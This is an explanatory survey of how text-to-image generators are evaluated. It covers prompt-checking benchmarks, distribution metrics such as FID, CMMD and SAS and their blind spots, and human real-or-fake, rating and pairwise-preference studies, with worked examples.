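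Kamath and colleagues combined the two in Soft-TIFA. It asks one question about each object, attribute, number and relation in the prompt (they call these atoms), takes the probability of each correct answer, and averages the probabilities. The arithmetic mean estimates how many atoms are right, and the geometric mean is meant to show whether the whole prompt is. For the picture with two pigs, suppose the model gives four atoms a probability of 0.95 and the number 0.1:

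$$\text{arithmetic: } \frac{4 \times 0.95 + 0.1}{5} = 0.78 \qquad \text{geometric: } \big(0.95^4 \times 0.1\big)^{1/5} \approx 0.61$$

The geometric mean is lower but still a high estimate of the chance that all five answers are right. If the answers were independent, that chance would be the product of their probabilities, about 0.08. This is probably one reason why Soft-TIFA's scores for whole prompts are higher than human scores for all eight models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, gets 44.6 from Soft-TIFA and 31.0 from people. Both rank the models in largely the same order.

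#### Agreement with people

Kamath and colleagues measured how often each of the three methods would rank a randomly chosen correct picture above a randomly chosen incorrect one. With Qwen3-VL as the vision-language model, TIFA did so 91.6% of the time, VQAScore 92.4% and the geometric form of Soft-TIFA 94.5%. These figures aren't comparable to GenEval's 83%, which is the share of verdicts that matched on a different set of images. The comparison also used prompts made from the same templates as Soft-TIFA's questions, whereas TIFA relies on a language model to write its questions, and that model may leave out part of a long prompt.

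Vision-language models drift too. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three models released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each model's scores agreed well with people's judgments on pictures from generators older than the model, and less well on pictures from newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, perhaps because short questions are easier to answer about an unfamiliar kind of picture, but they do not rule out that it will drift in time. They also found that the vision-language models judged verbs more strictly than people did.

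Counting is a more serious weakness. Hu and colleagues compared a vision-language model's answers with people's on 117 hard questions about things like numbers and angles. Asked directly, the model agreed with people in 68.4% of cases. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the model first marked the evidence on the picture, for example by drawing a box around every die. The model checked each box and redrew any that were wrong, and an ordinary program counted them.

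### Scores on the newer tests

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts with 3 to 10 atoms each. Human raters judged that the best model, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, got 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of the prompts. The second figure mostly follows from the first. If each atom had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, a prompt with 3 atoms would succeed 62% of the time, one with 10 atoms would succeed 20% of the time, and the average over the whole test would be 38%. In practice, models do well on objects and worse on numbers, positions and verbs, with or without expanded prompts. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly only 60% of the time.

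*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) turns the prompt into a list of requirements, tests each picture against the list, and edits the picture or starts again if any requirement fails. With the generator FLUX.2-Klein-9B, this raised the Soft-TIFA score for whole prompts from 34.2% to 71.5%, using an average of 13.6 runs of the image models per prompt. Generating 32 pictures and keeping the one with the best overall score reached only 41.6%, so knowing which requirement failed made a large difference. However, the method relies partly on a Qwen3-VL model to check its pictures, and Soft-TIFA normally uses a smaller model of the same family, so both may misjudge the same pictures.

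The prompts in *GenOlympiad*, an October 2026 paper with 801 tasks, are harder still. One is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and another is for 23 dice that add up to 131. A picture gets no marks if it fails any of the easy questions, such as whether the tops of the dice are clearly visible. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the picture passes every question, easy and hard.

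| Test | Best image generator | Whole prompts right | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, expanded prompts | 96.7% | people |
| GenEval 2 | Qwen-Image, expanded prompts | 35.8% | people |
| *GenOlympiad* | Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% | program with vision-language model |

Each new test was built to be harder than the last, so the falling scores do not mean that generators got worse. Hu and colleagues chose prompts that current models fail on, and they note that the scores don't represent performance on easy prompts.

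Part of the difficulty is working out what to draw. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. The score rose from 6.5 to 55.8 on tasks that involve a calculation, like the dice, but fell from 18.4 to 12.5 on spatial and three-dimensional tasks.

Hu and colleagues leave out a task if the vision-language model can't mark the evidence reliably, for instance because the objects are too small or overlap. They did this more often for weaker generators. If many of the omitted pictures were also wrong, the weaker generators' scores are too high, and the real gap between them and the best is wider than the published one.

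The choice of seed also affects these scores. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one picture per prompt, a geometric-mean score for whole prompts varies by about 1.3 points for one generator and 2.4 for another. Averaging four pictures per prompt reduces this to 0.6 and 1.2. A lead of two or three points between models tested on one picture per prompt may therefore be due to the choice of seed.

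### What a full score leaves unjudged

GenEval's simplest prompts ask for a photo of one object, and the program checks only that the object is there. It doesn't check that the picture looks like a photo, that the object is well formed, or that the rest of the scene is right, so a bench with five legs passes if the detector recognises it as a bench. Kamath and colleagues asked people separately whether the picture matched the prompt and whether the objects were well formed, to keep people from confusing the two, and used only the first answer. *DynEval* (2026) scores the match and the image quality together because existing automatic evaluators often miss such failures or score them inconsistently.

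GenEval's score doesn't measure diversity either. It averages results over four pictures per prompt, so a generator that returned the same correct picture four times would score as well as one that returned four different correct pictures. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) lists diversity, style and text rendering among the things GenEval does not measure, and covers them in its own 2,440 prompts.

Checks based on the prompt also miss anything that the generator adds unasked. If a generator gives every scene a sunset, its pictures for "a photo of a bench" still pass. To catch such habits, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* has a vision-language model answer four yes-or-no questions about unrequested styles for every picture, whatever the prompt. This works for habits that the researchers already suspect.

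Some prompts contain nothing definite to check. Kamath and colleagues wrote theirs from templates, partly to avoid sentences like one in an older test that begins "The rich, complex flavors of the aged wine tantalized the palate". One reader might accept a picture of a glass of wine, while another expects to see somebody enjoying it. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) notes that existing tests measure predetermined visual facts and rarely deal with abstract concepts. It tests abstract concepts by putting questions to a vision-language model too, without tying a concept to one symbol. Somebody still has to decide what counts as showing loneliness, for example, and people may disagree about that even if they agree that a picture contains three pigs.

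## What automatic metrics measure and miss

Prompt checks score one image at a time, while the usual metrics for realism and variety compare whole collections. There is no correct image to compare a single generated bedroom with, but 50,000 generated bedrooms should together resemble 50,000 photographs of bedrooms. Comparing the collections pixel by pixel would bring back the problems of squared error, so most metrics run every image through a pretrained feature extractor and compare the resulting lists of numbers.

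### The Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the Inception Score in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) as a basis for comparing generators. Its input is a set of generated images. The feature extractor is Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the features are the probabilities it gives to the labels:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x_i)\,\Vert\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

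Here $p(y \mid x_i)$ is the list of probabilities for image $x_i$, and $p(y)$ is usually the average of these lists over all the generated images. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 when the two lists are the same and grows as they become more different. The score ranges from 1 to 1,000, and higher is better.

Suppose the classifier is certain that half of the images show a goldfish and the other half a tabby cat. Each divergence is then ln 2, and the score is 2. If every image shows a goldfish, each list equals the average and the score is 1. The score is also 1 if every image is a blur that the classifier rates as 50% goldfish and 50% tabby. A high score therefore requires images that the classifier can recognise and that cover many labels. The score doesn't measure variety within a label, so a generator that stored one picture for each category and returned them in equal numbers could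 score close to 1,000.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, point out that the Inception Score ignores real images. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, describe $p(y)$ as the label frequencies in the training data, which would bring in real images indirectly. Even with that definition, the formula would not compare a generated goldfish with a photograph of one.

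### FID in one dimension

Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance in 2017. Its inputs are usually 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. The feature extractor is again Inception-V3, but FID uses the 2,048 numbers from the layer just before the label scores. For each set of images, a program calculates the mean $\mu$ of these features and their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The output is one number, and lower is better:

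$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The letters $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, the covariance is the square of the standard deviation $\sigma$, and the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{FID} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2.$$

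If the real features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 2, FID is 1 + 1 = 2. The first term measures the difference in means, and the second measures the difference in standard deviations. A generator whose features all equal 1 has a standard deviation of 0, so its FID is also 1 + 1 = 2. A generator whose images vary too much can therefore get the same FID as one that makes the same image every time.

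FID can also miss a difference completely. If generated features are always −1 or +1, equally often, their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. A standard normal distribution has the same mean and standard deviation, so the FID between the two is 0. But about two-thirds of the values in a standard normal distribution lie between −1 and +1, where the generated features have none.

#### What FID Hides

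*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that for any distribution of features that varies at all, there is a different one with the same mean and covariance, so the FID between them is 0. Chen also started from 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until their Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of real ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise to a person, but their FID was 24.7, lower than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs that were not in the reference set.

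Real photographs score so badly here because 512 images are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. A larger sample reduces this error, but the metric still can't distinguish sets of features that have the same mean and covariance. In another test, Chen constructed features that formed two clusters but matched the mean and covariance of features from real photographs. The artificial features scored 24.5 and the real ones 24.3 with 2,000 samples, and 2.00 and 1.99 with 25,000.

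Nobody trains an ordinary generator to match these two statistics, so the noise images prove that a low FID can be meaningless but not that it often is. Chen proposes another measure, ZID, based on how similar the images within each collection are to one another. It compares these similarities with those found after randomly shuffling the labels "real" and "generated". If the generated images resemble each other more than images in the shuffled collections do, and the real ones less, the generator has too little variety. ZID reports the direction of this difference separately from its overall score. The noise images scored 17.2 and the held-out photographs 0.86, and none of 499 random shuffles gave a score as high as 17.2. But ZID uses the same kind of features as FID, so it can't detect a fault that the feature extractor has discarded.

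### Precision and recall

FID combines fidelity and diversity in one number. Precision and recall separate them. The inputs are the features of real and generated images, typically 10,000 of each, from Inception-V3 or another extractor. Around each real image's features, a program draws a ball that just reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, with $k$ often set to 5. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls:

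$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big[x_i^g \in \bigcup_j B\big(x_j^r,\, d_k(x_j^r)\big)\Big]$$

$B(x, d)$ is the ball with centre $x$ and radius $d$, and $d_k(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Recall is instead the share of real images that fall inside the balls around the generated images. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. If the real photographs show cats and dogs, a generator that produces only excellent images of cats should have high precision and low recall.

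The separation is less clean when the features contain an outlier. For example, with a single feature and $k = 1$, the real values could be 0, 1, 2 and 10 and the generated values 0.5, 1.5 and 5. The ball around 10 extends to its nearest real neighbor, 2, so its radius is 8 and it contains the generated value 5. Precision is therefore 1, although the real value closest to 5 is 3 away. Recall is 0.75, because the generated balls cover 0, 1 and 2 but not 10.

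Density, a later variant of precision, counts how many balls contain each generated value, not just whether any does. The values 0.5 and 1.5 each lie in two balls and 5 lies in one, so a single large ball affects the score less. Coverage, the matching variant of recall, is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image.

Stein and colleagues found that high precision didn't consistently mean people took a generator's images for real, even when the metric used features from an extractor the researchers otherwise considered good. Recall and coverage, which should measure only diversity, rose with human ratings of realism. In practice, these metrics don't measure realism and diversity separately.

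### CMMD

Jayasumana and colleagues introduced CMMD in 2024, in *Rethinking FID*, and changed both parts of the metric. The inputs are again real and generated images. The feature extractor is CLIP, which did not learn from ImageNet's labels. The formula is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares pairs of images and doesn't reduce each collection to a mean and a covariance:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[k(x, x')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k(y, y')\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(x, y)\big], \qquad k(u,v) = e^{-\lVert u - v\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

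$x$ and $x'$ are the features of two real images, and $y$ and $y'$ are those of two generated images. The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Lower results are better, and the result is 0 if the two collections have the same distribution, because a real and a generated image are then on average as similar as two images from one collection.

This formula can distinguish the two distributions even though the FID between them is 0. With a width of $\sigma = 1$, the average similarity is 0.577 for two values from the standard normal distribution, 0.568 for two values that are each −1 or +1, and 0.551 for one value from each distribution. The result is 0.577 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.551, or about 0.044 if the averages aren't rounded first. But with $\sigma = 10$, the value that CMMD uses for CLIP's features, every pair of values is almost equally similar and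 the result is practically zero.

| Metric | Images it needs | Usual features | Output | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | generated | label probabilities from Inception-V3 | 1 to 1,000 | higher |
| FID | real and generated | 2,048 numbers from Inception-V3 | 0 upwards | lower |
| Precision and recall | real and generated | an inner layer of Inception-V3 or another network | two numbers from 0 to 1 | higher |
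| CMMD | real and generated | CLIP | 0 upwards | lower |

### What a classifier's features leave out

A better formula can't restore information that the feature extractor has removed. Inception-V3 was trained only to tell 1,000 categories apart. A cat with smeared fur or an extra toe is still a cat, so a classifier would gain nothing by giving its picture quite different features than an ordinary cat photo, and might make more mistakes. Training therefore encourages features that stay the same when such details change, and generators often make their mistakes in these details. Ristori and colleagues list subtle texture inconsistencies, high-frequency artefacts and small geometric distortions as examples.

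FID's features also lose most information about position. Inception-V3's last layers produce 2,048 grids of 8 × 8 cells, and the network averages each grid to a single number, so swapping two cells would not change the result. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues contrast this with features known to match human judgements of similarity. Those features have about 6 million numbers per image, partly because they record where each pattern occurs. 50,000 images are too few to reliably estimate the statistics of 6 million features, so a metric that compares collections of images may have to give up some of this detail.

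Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite evidence that ImageNet classifiers rely on texture more than on shape. Fur and scales help to separate dogs from fish, so a classifier's features should preserve the differences between them. Telling real fur from slightly wrong fur helps much less with classification, so the features are less likely to preserve that difference.

### ImageNet classes in FID

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM to find out which parts of a picture affect FID. They calculated the statistics of 49,999 generated images in advance, added one more image, and used FID as the target score. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the added image influence FID most.

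They applied this to FFHQ, a portrait dataset. ImageNet has no category for a face or a person, so Inception-V3 classifies the portraits by whatever else it finds, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduation cap. The heatmaps were brightest on these objects and mostly left out the face. In pictures of cats, which ImageNet does include, the heatmaps highlighted the animal more often. Adding noise to the bright regions of portraits raised FID more than adding it to the dark regions.

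A generator might then improve its FID by getting the number of bow ties right. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this by changing only which of StyleGAN2's pictures they counted, without altering the generator. If bow ties are too rare among the generated portraits, for instance, selecting more portraits that have one corrects the proportion without improving any face. When the researchers selected pictures so that each ImageNet label came first as often as it did among real pictures, FID fell by 8% to 11% on five collections.

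In a stronger version of the test, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues gave each of 250,000 generated pictures a weight, adjusted the weights to make FID as low as possible, and then drew 50,000 pictures at random with the weights as probabilities. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 for portraits, and from 12.96 to 3.59 for a collection of places, a drop of 72%. They remark that a 60% improvement would normally count as a breakthrough that anyone could see. But portraits with high weights had visible faults about as often as those with low weights. When they replaced Inception-V3 with CLIP, the same selection lowered the distance by only 4% to 11%. The selected pictures may have been slightly better, but most of the improvement in FID did not reflect a visible improvement in the pictures.

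The selection also lowered the Kernel Inception Distance by 87% or more. That metric applies an MMD formula to Inception features, so replacing the formula while keeping Inception-V3 doesn't solve the problem.

A generator can also learn during training to lower its FID without making better pictures. In a GAN called Projected FastGAN, the discriminator uses a network already trained to classify ImageNet images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 at a point where the two had similar FIDs for portraits. Projected FastGAN's faces were clearly more distorted, and they also scored worse on the CLIP-based distance. They believe the discriminator had led the generator to reproduce whatever ImageNet classifiers respond to. This explanation is plausible but rests on one comparison. If it is right, FID is least reliable when the generator's training and its evaluation both use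 an ImageNet classifier.

### The comparison with human judgement

Stein and colleagues tested how well the metrics agree with people. They collected images from 41 generators, with 100,000 images from most of them. The generators were trained on four collections of photographs: CIFAR10 (tiny pictures in ten categories), ImageNet, FFHQ and LSUN-Bedroom. The researchers applied 17 metrics with nine feature extractors. They also paid more than 1,000 participants, who made about 207,000 judgements of whether a single image was real or generated. The human error rate is the share of these judgements that were wrong. A higher rate means more realistic images, and the rate would be 50% if people could only guess.

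FID and human judgement often disagreed. The table shows some of the ImageNet generators, ordered by FID.

| Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL-2 | diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% |
| LDM | diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 15.8% |
| DiT-XL-2, strong guidance | diffusion | 17.24 | 33.0% |

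StyleGAN-XL has almost the same FID as DiT-XL-2, but people mistook its images for real ones about half as often. On three of the four image collections, diffusion models fooled people significantly more often than any other type of model, and on portraits they did about as well as GANs. Stein and colleagues conclude that metrics based on Inception-V3, such as FID, are unfair to diffusion models.

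#### Diversity as another explanation

Unlike the human error rate, FID also measures diversity, so diffusion models might have a worse FID because their images are realistic but too similar to one another. Stein and colleagues tested this within each ImageNet category using the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set. GigaGAN's diversity was further from that of real photographs than most diffusion models' diversity, yet it had a better FID than several of them. A lack of diversity therefore can't explain the general pattern.

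Low diversity explains part of the last row of the table. Guidance is a setting that makes a diffusion model follow its label or prompt more closely but reduces variety. With DINOv2 features, the average Vendi score per category, a measure of diversity, was 15.9 for real photographs, 14.2 for DiT-XL-2 and 5.6 for DiT-XL-2 with strong guidance. The guided version fooled people most often, but a lower score for diversity was justified. Chen's ZID also identifies the effect of strong guidance as too little variety, while FID doesn't show whether variety is too low or too high.

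#### Replacing the feature extractor

Stein and colleagues then kept FID's formula and changed the feature extractor. With the same extractor, FID's formula and the kernel formula ranked the generators in nearly the same order, so the extractor mattered more than the formula. They recommend DINOv2, which learned from 142 million unlabeled images by matching different views of the same image. DINOv2's heatmaps covered both the main objects and the rest of the scene.

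Training a feature extractor without labels is not enough to make it match human judgments. SimCLRv2 was trained to produce similar features for heavily altered copies of the same photograph, and it was one of the extractors that agreed least with people. Its training directly taught it to ignore some of the changes that a grader of images should notice.

Stein and colleagues recommended DINOv2 partly because it agreed with the human data they had collected, so a test with new generators and new human judgements would provide stronger evidence for it. They also warn that their results may not apply to medical or astronomical images.

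#### Copies of training photographs

A generator that only returned its training photographs would have an FID near 0 and almost perfect precision and recall, although it had created nothing new. Stein and colleagues checked whether good scores came from copying. Most of the CIFAR10 generators produced some nearly exact copies. On the three collections with larger images, they found no conclusive evidence of pixel-by-pixel copying. Some generated images there closely resembled a particular training photograph, but fewer than 0.5% of DiT-XL-2's images did.

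Stein and colleagues also tested three metrics meant to detect copying and found none reliable. Two of them gave similar results when the training photographs were replaced with others that the generators had never received and so could not have copied, which means these metrics must have been responding mainly to something other than copying. They recommend searching for copies directly, though this takes more work and the threshold for calling an image a copy needs adjusting by hand.

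### A classifier for each generator

Ristori and colleagues (October 2026) train a new classifier for each generator instead of using a pretrained feature extractor. Each classifier learns to separate the generator's images from real ones, using 45,000 of each. This task is closer to what people did in Stein and colleagues' experiment than recognising a goldfish would be. The classifier's output also provides a target score for a saliency map.

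The classifier's accuracy is the first part of the grade, because a good generator's images should be hard to tell from photographs. But networks detect differences that people don't, and many of these classifiers are almost always right, even about generators whose images people often mistake for photographs. Accuracy alone therefore can't rank the generators well.

The second part comes from integrated gradients. Ristori and colleagues take the median size of the attributions in each image, average it over many images and multiply by a constant. With $a$ for the accuracy and $s$ for this saliency value, the grade is

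$$\mathrm{SAS} = a + a^{100}(1 - s)$$

and lower is better. The high power means that saliency counts only when the classifier is nearly perfect. If $s = 0.4$, an accuracy of 1 gives a grade of 1.6. An accuracy of 0.99 gives 0.99 + 0.366 × 0.6 = 1.21, and at 0.95 the second term almost vanishes, leaving 0.954.

In the formula, a larger saliency value means a better generator, although strong attributions might be expected to mark obvious faults. Ristori and colleagues observed this relationship in their data, mainly for classifiers that had learned the characteristics of one particular generator. The use of the median may explain it, because a few very bright pixels barely affect a median. It would stay low if an obvious fault were confined to one corner, but rise if weak evidence were spread over the whole picture.

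Each classifier specialises in images from its own generator. Those trained on portraits recognised 99.5% of the images from their own generator but only 0.03% of those from other generators, and classified the rest as real. For ImageNet, the figures were 91% and 14%. The classifiers would be useless as general detectors of generated images, but they suit a method meant to grade one generator at a time.

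#### The correlations

If lower values of a metric are better, a metric that agrees with people should correlate negatively with the human error rate. As a generator improves, its distance from real images should fall and people's errors should rise. A correlation of −1 would mean that the points, one for each generator, lie exactly on a falling line. A positive correlation means that generators with worse scores tended to fool people more. The signs are reversed for precision, recall and other metrics where higher is better.

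Ristori and colleagues calculated these correlations with the human data from Stein and colleagues. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Metric | CIFAR10 | ImageNet | LSUN-Bedroom | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, Inception-V3 (FID) | −0.96* | +0.37 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | −0.98* | −0.76* | −0.93* | −0.50 |
| CMMD | −0.96* | −0.67* | −0.98* | −0.20 |
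| SAS | −0.77* | −0.69* | −0.96* | −0.90* |

FID correlates very well with human judgments on CIFAR10, but on ImageNet the correlation has the wrong sign, even though Inception-V3, the network FID uses, was trained on ImageNet. Training a network to recognize categories doesn't make it sensitive to badly drawn members of them. The generators tested on CIFAR10 also ranged from very poor to excellent, with human error rates from 9% to 44%, and such large differences are easier for any metric to detect.

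SAS is the only metric in the comparison that correlates significantly with human judgement on all four collections. DINOv2 does better on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, and CMMD does better on CIFAR10 and bedrooms, so the main advantage of SAS is on portraits. With only nine portrait generators, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 in size to be significant. FID's correlation of −0.61 on portraits falls just short, but FID may still be related to human judgement there.

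The result depends partly on how Ristori and colleagues built the grade. They tried eight ways of summarising the saliency maps, and five, including the median, gave significant correlations on all four collections. With the mean, the ImageNet correlation was −0.58 and not significant. Grad-CAM's coarse maps also worked less well than integrated gradients on the larger images. They compared these options using the same human judgements they used to evaluate SAS, so its correlations may be somewhat lower on new generators.

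They also used their own classifiers' features in the Fréchet formula. The correlation was −0.32 on ImageNet and −0.77 on bedrooms, better than FID in both cases but worse than DINOv2. With DINOv2 features, switching from the Fréchet formula to MMD strengthened the correlation on portraits from −0.50 to −0.79 but weakened it on ImageNet from −0.76 to −0.46.

SAS also fails to penalize copying. A classifier could not distinguish training photographs from exact copies, so its accuracy would be about 0.5 and the generator would get an excellent score. Scoring one generator took about 35 minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with 25 for the DINOv2 distance. Ristori and colleagues consider this acceptable for comparing finished generators but probably too slow for frequent checks during training.

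### The case for keeping FID

Developers need automatic metrics because they may want to compare hundreds of versions of a generator and can't ask people to judge each one. FID takes little compute, and it is repeatable if the procedure stays the same. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues evaluated one portrait generator ten times with different random seeds and got an average FID of 5.30, with a standard deviation of only 0.04.

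Small changes in the procedure have much larger effects. The same generator's FID was 11.65 when computed from 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images instead of 50,000 of each. Replacing the TensorFlow copy of Inception-V3 with the PyTorch copy, which has different weights, lowered its FID from 5.30 to 3.69. Stein and colleagues found that the method of shrinking the photographs could change FID by 1.0. The best portrait generators in their study had FIDs of 2.11 and 2.26, so using a figure copied from another paper in a comparison can easily reverse a ranking.

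Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID useful. They report that large values reliably indicate failed training and that FID works well for following one training run or comparing small changes to its settings. Their evidence is partly informal and includes conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generators. Bau and colleagues used FID in a similar way, to compare a generator with a repaired version of itself, and human raters agreed that the repair had helped. FID comparisons are riskier when two generators differ in design or training, because one may reproduce bow ties and seat belts better for reasons unrelated to the quality of its faces.

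For such comparisons, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues advise confirming an improvement with features that don't come from an ImageNet classifier. Stein and colleagues want to replace Inception-V3 in every metric but keep the Fréchet formula. The extra computation is moderate. On one older graphics processor, their recommended version of DINOv2 processed 50,000 images in about 15 minutes, and a smaller version that gave similar results took about 4 minutes. A developer could use the smaller version during training and the larger one for the final comparison, and still report FID for comparison with older work that followed the same procedure.

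## How people judge generated images, and why they disagree

Stein and colleagues, and later Ristori and colleagues, tested automatic metrics by comparing them with the human error rate, which is how often people are wrong about whether an image is real or generated. Other studies ask people to rate an image on a scale or choose the better of two. A generator can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

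### Real or generated

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test used to measure the human error rate. Each participant views 100 images one at a time, with no time limit, and labels each one real or fake. Participants know that half are photographs from the generator's training set and half are generated. Mistaking a photograph for a fake also counts as an error.

When participants judged face pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, their error rate was 50.7% for a GAN called StyleGAN and 3.8% for an older one, WGAN-GP. The StyleGAN figure is the average of the 62.2% of generated faces that participants took for real and the 39.3% of photographs that they took for fake. They answered "real" for 60.7% of the photographs, almost the same rate as for the generated faces, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

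A StyleGAN trained on larger portraits, of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, had an error rate of only 27.6%. The extra detail in larger pictures may have contributed, but the photographs and the trained network were different too. Error rates are therefore comparable only between generators tested against the same photographs. The rate also depended on a setting called truncation, which avoids unusual latent vectors and makes the images less varied. Without it, the rate was 19.0%. Truncation raises the error rate by making the images more realistic, while the loss of variety barely affects it.

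Zhou and colleagues also built a timed version. A program flashes an image, then covers it with noise patterns so that no afterimage remains, and the participant judges whether the image was real. The program shortens the next display after a correct answer and lengthens it after a wrong one, until it finds the shortest time at which the participant is still right about 75% of the time. For the truncated StyleGAN portraits, this was 363 milliseconds. The two weakest GANs both scored near the minimum of 100 milliseconds, so the timed test couldn't separate them, although their untimed error rates were 10.0% and 3.8%. The timed test also took an hour per participant, compared with ten minutes for the untimed one.

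To take part, people had to correctly classify at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the fake ones in a trial round. They then earned two cents for each correct answer. The error rate therefore describes attentive people with some skill at spotting fakes, and casual viewers would probably make more mistakes.

### Ratings on a scale

The real-or-generated test does not measure whether an image fits its prompt. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much an image looked like a real photo and how well it matched its text. They chose ratings because a choice between two images shows only which one is better, and both may be bad. Ratings also remain usable after the generators in a comparison become outdated. But people find it harder to give consistent ratings than to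 compare two images.

The average rating can hide a disagreement. If every rater gives an image 3, its average is 3, but the average is also 3 if half of them give it 1 and the other half give it 5. Peng and colleagues, who collected ratings of face-swap videos, describe the typical spread with a formula:

$$\sigma^2 = a\,(m-1)(5-m)$$

Here $m$ is a video's average rating, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its individual ratings, and $a$ was 0.18 in their final data. For a video with an average of 3, the variance is 0.72, so individual ratings typically differ from the average by about 0.85 points. But when Peng and colleagues split their raters into two groups, with about 46 ratings per video from each, the two sets of averages had a rank correlation of 0.97. With about five ratings per video, the correlation was around 0.75. Adding raters makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the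 disagreement among them.

### Choices between two images

To turn many choices into a score for each generator, researchers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each competitor a score $s$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Suppose generator A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with B, and B wins 60 of 100 with C. A's odds against B are 3 to 1, so their scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. B's odds against C are 1.5 to 1, so their scores differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If C's score is 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is 1.50. The model predicts that A would beat C with odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, although nobody has compared them. Many leaderboards multiply these scores by about 174 to convert them to the Elo scale used in chess, on which A leads B by 191 points.

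The prediction for A and C is only right if a single score per generator can describe what people prefer. Suppose instead that three judges rank three images like this:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Of three judges ranking images A, B and C, judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Any overall ranking therefore contradicts the majority on at least one pair. Each judge is consistent, and the cycle comes only from combining their votes. This could happen if one judge cared most about realism, another about how well the image matched the prompt, and the third about colour.

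Each image wins three of its six comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning any comparison. A reader of the leaderboard might conclude that the judges have no preferences. More votes from the same three judges would not change the scores. The example shows that cycles can happen but doesn't show that they are common. Researchers can look for cycles by comparing the win rates that the model predicts with the actual ones.

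### How often raters agree

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to rank images made from the same prompt. The rankings covered 8,878 prompts and yielded 136,892 pairs of images. On 40 other prompts, the researchers measured how often two people preferred the same image in a pair. Two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time and two of the researchers agreed 71.2% of the time, while guessing would give 50% agreement.

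If each annotator independently picks the more popular image of a pair with probability $q$, two annotators agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. An agreement rate of 65.3% corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.78, so an annotator would pick the less popular image more than one time in five.

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected choices from people who were making images for themselves. In their web app, a user writes a prompt, looks at two images, and picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one. Friends and colleagues of the researchers later tried to predict these choices and scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. Guessing scores above 50% because of the half points given for ties. Kirstain and colleagues point out that the people predicting didn't know what the user had in mind. Someone who types "a dog on a beach" may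 be thinking of her own dog. Some of the errors therefore come from missing information rather than different tastes.

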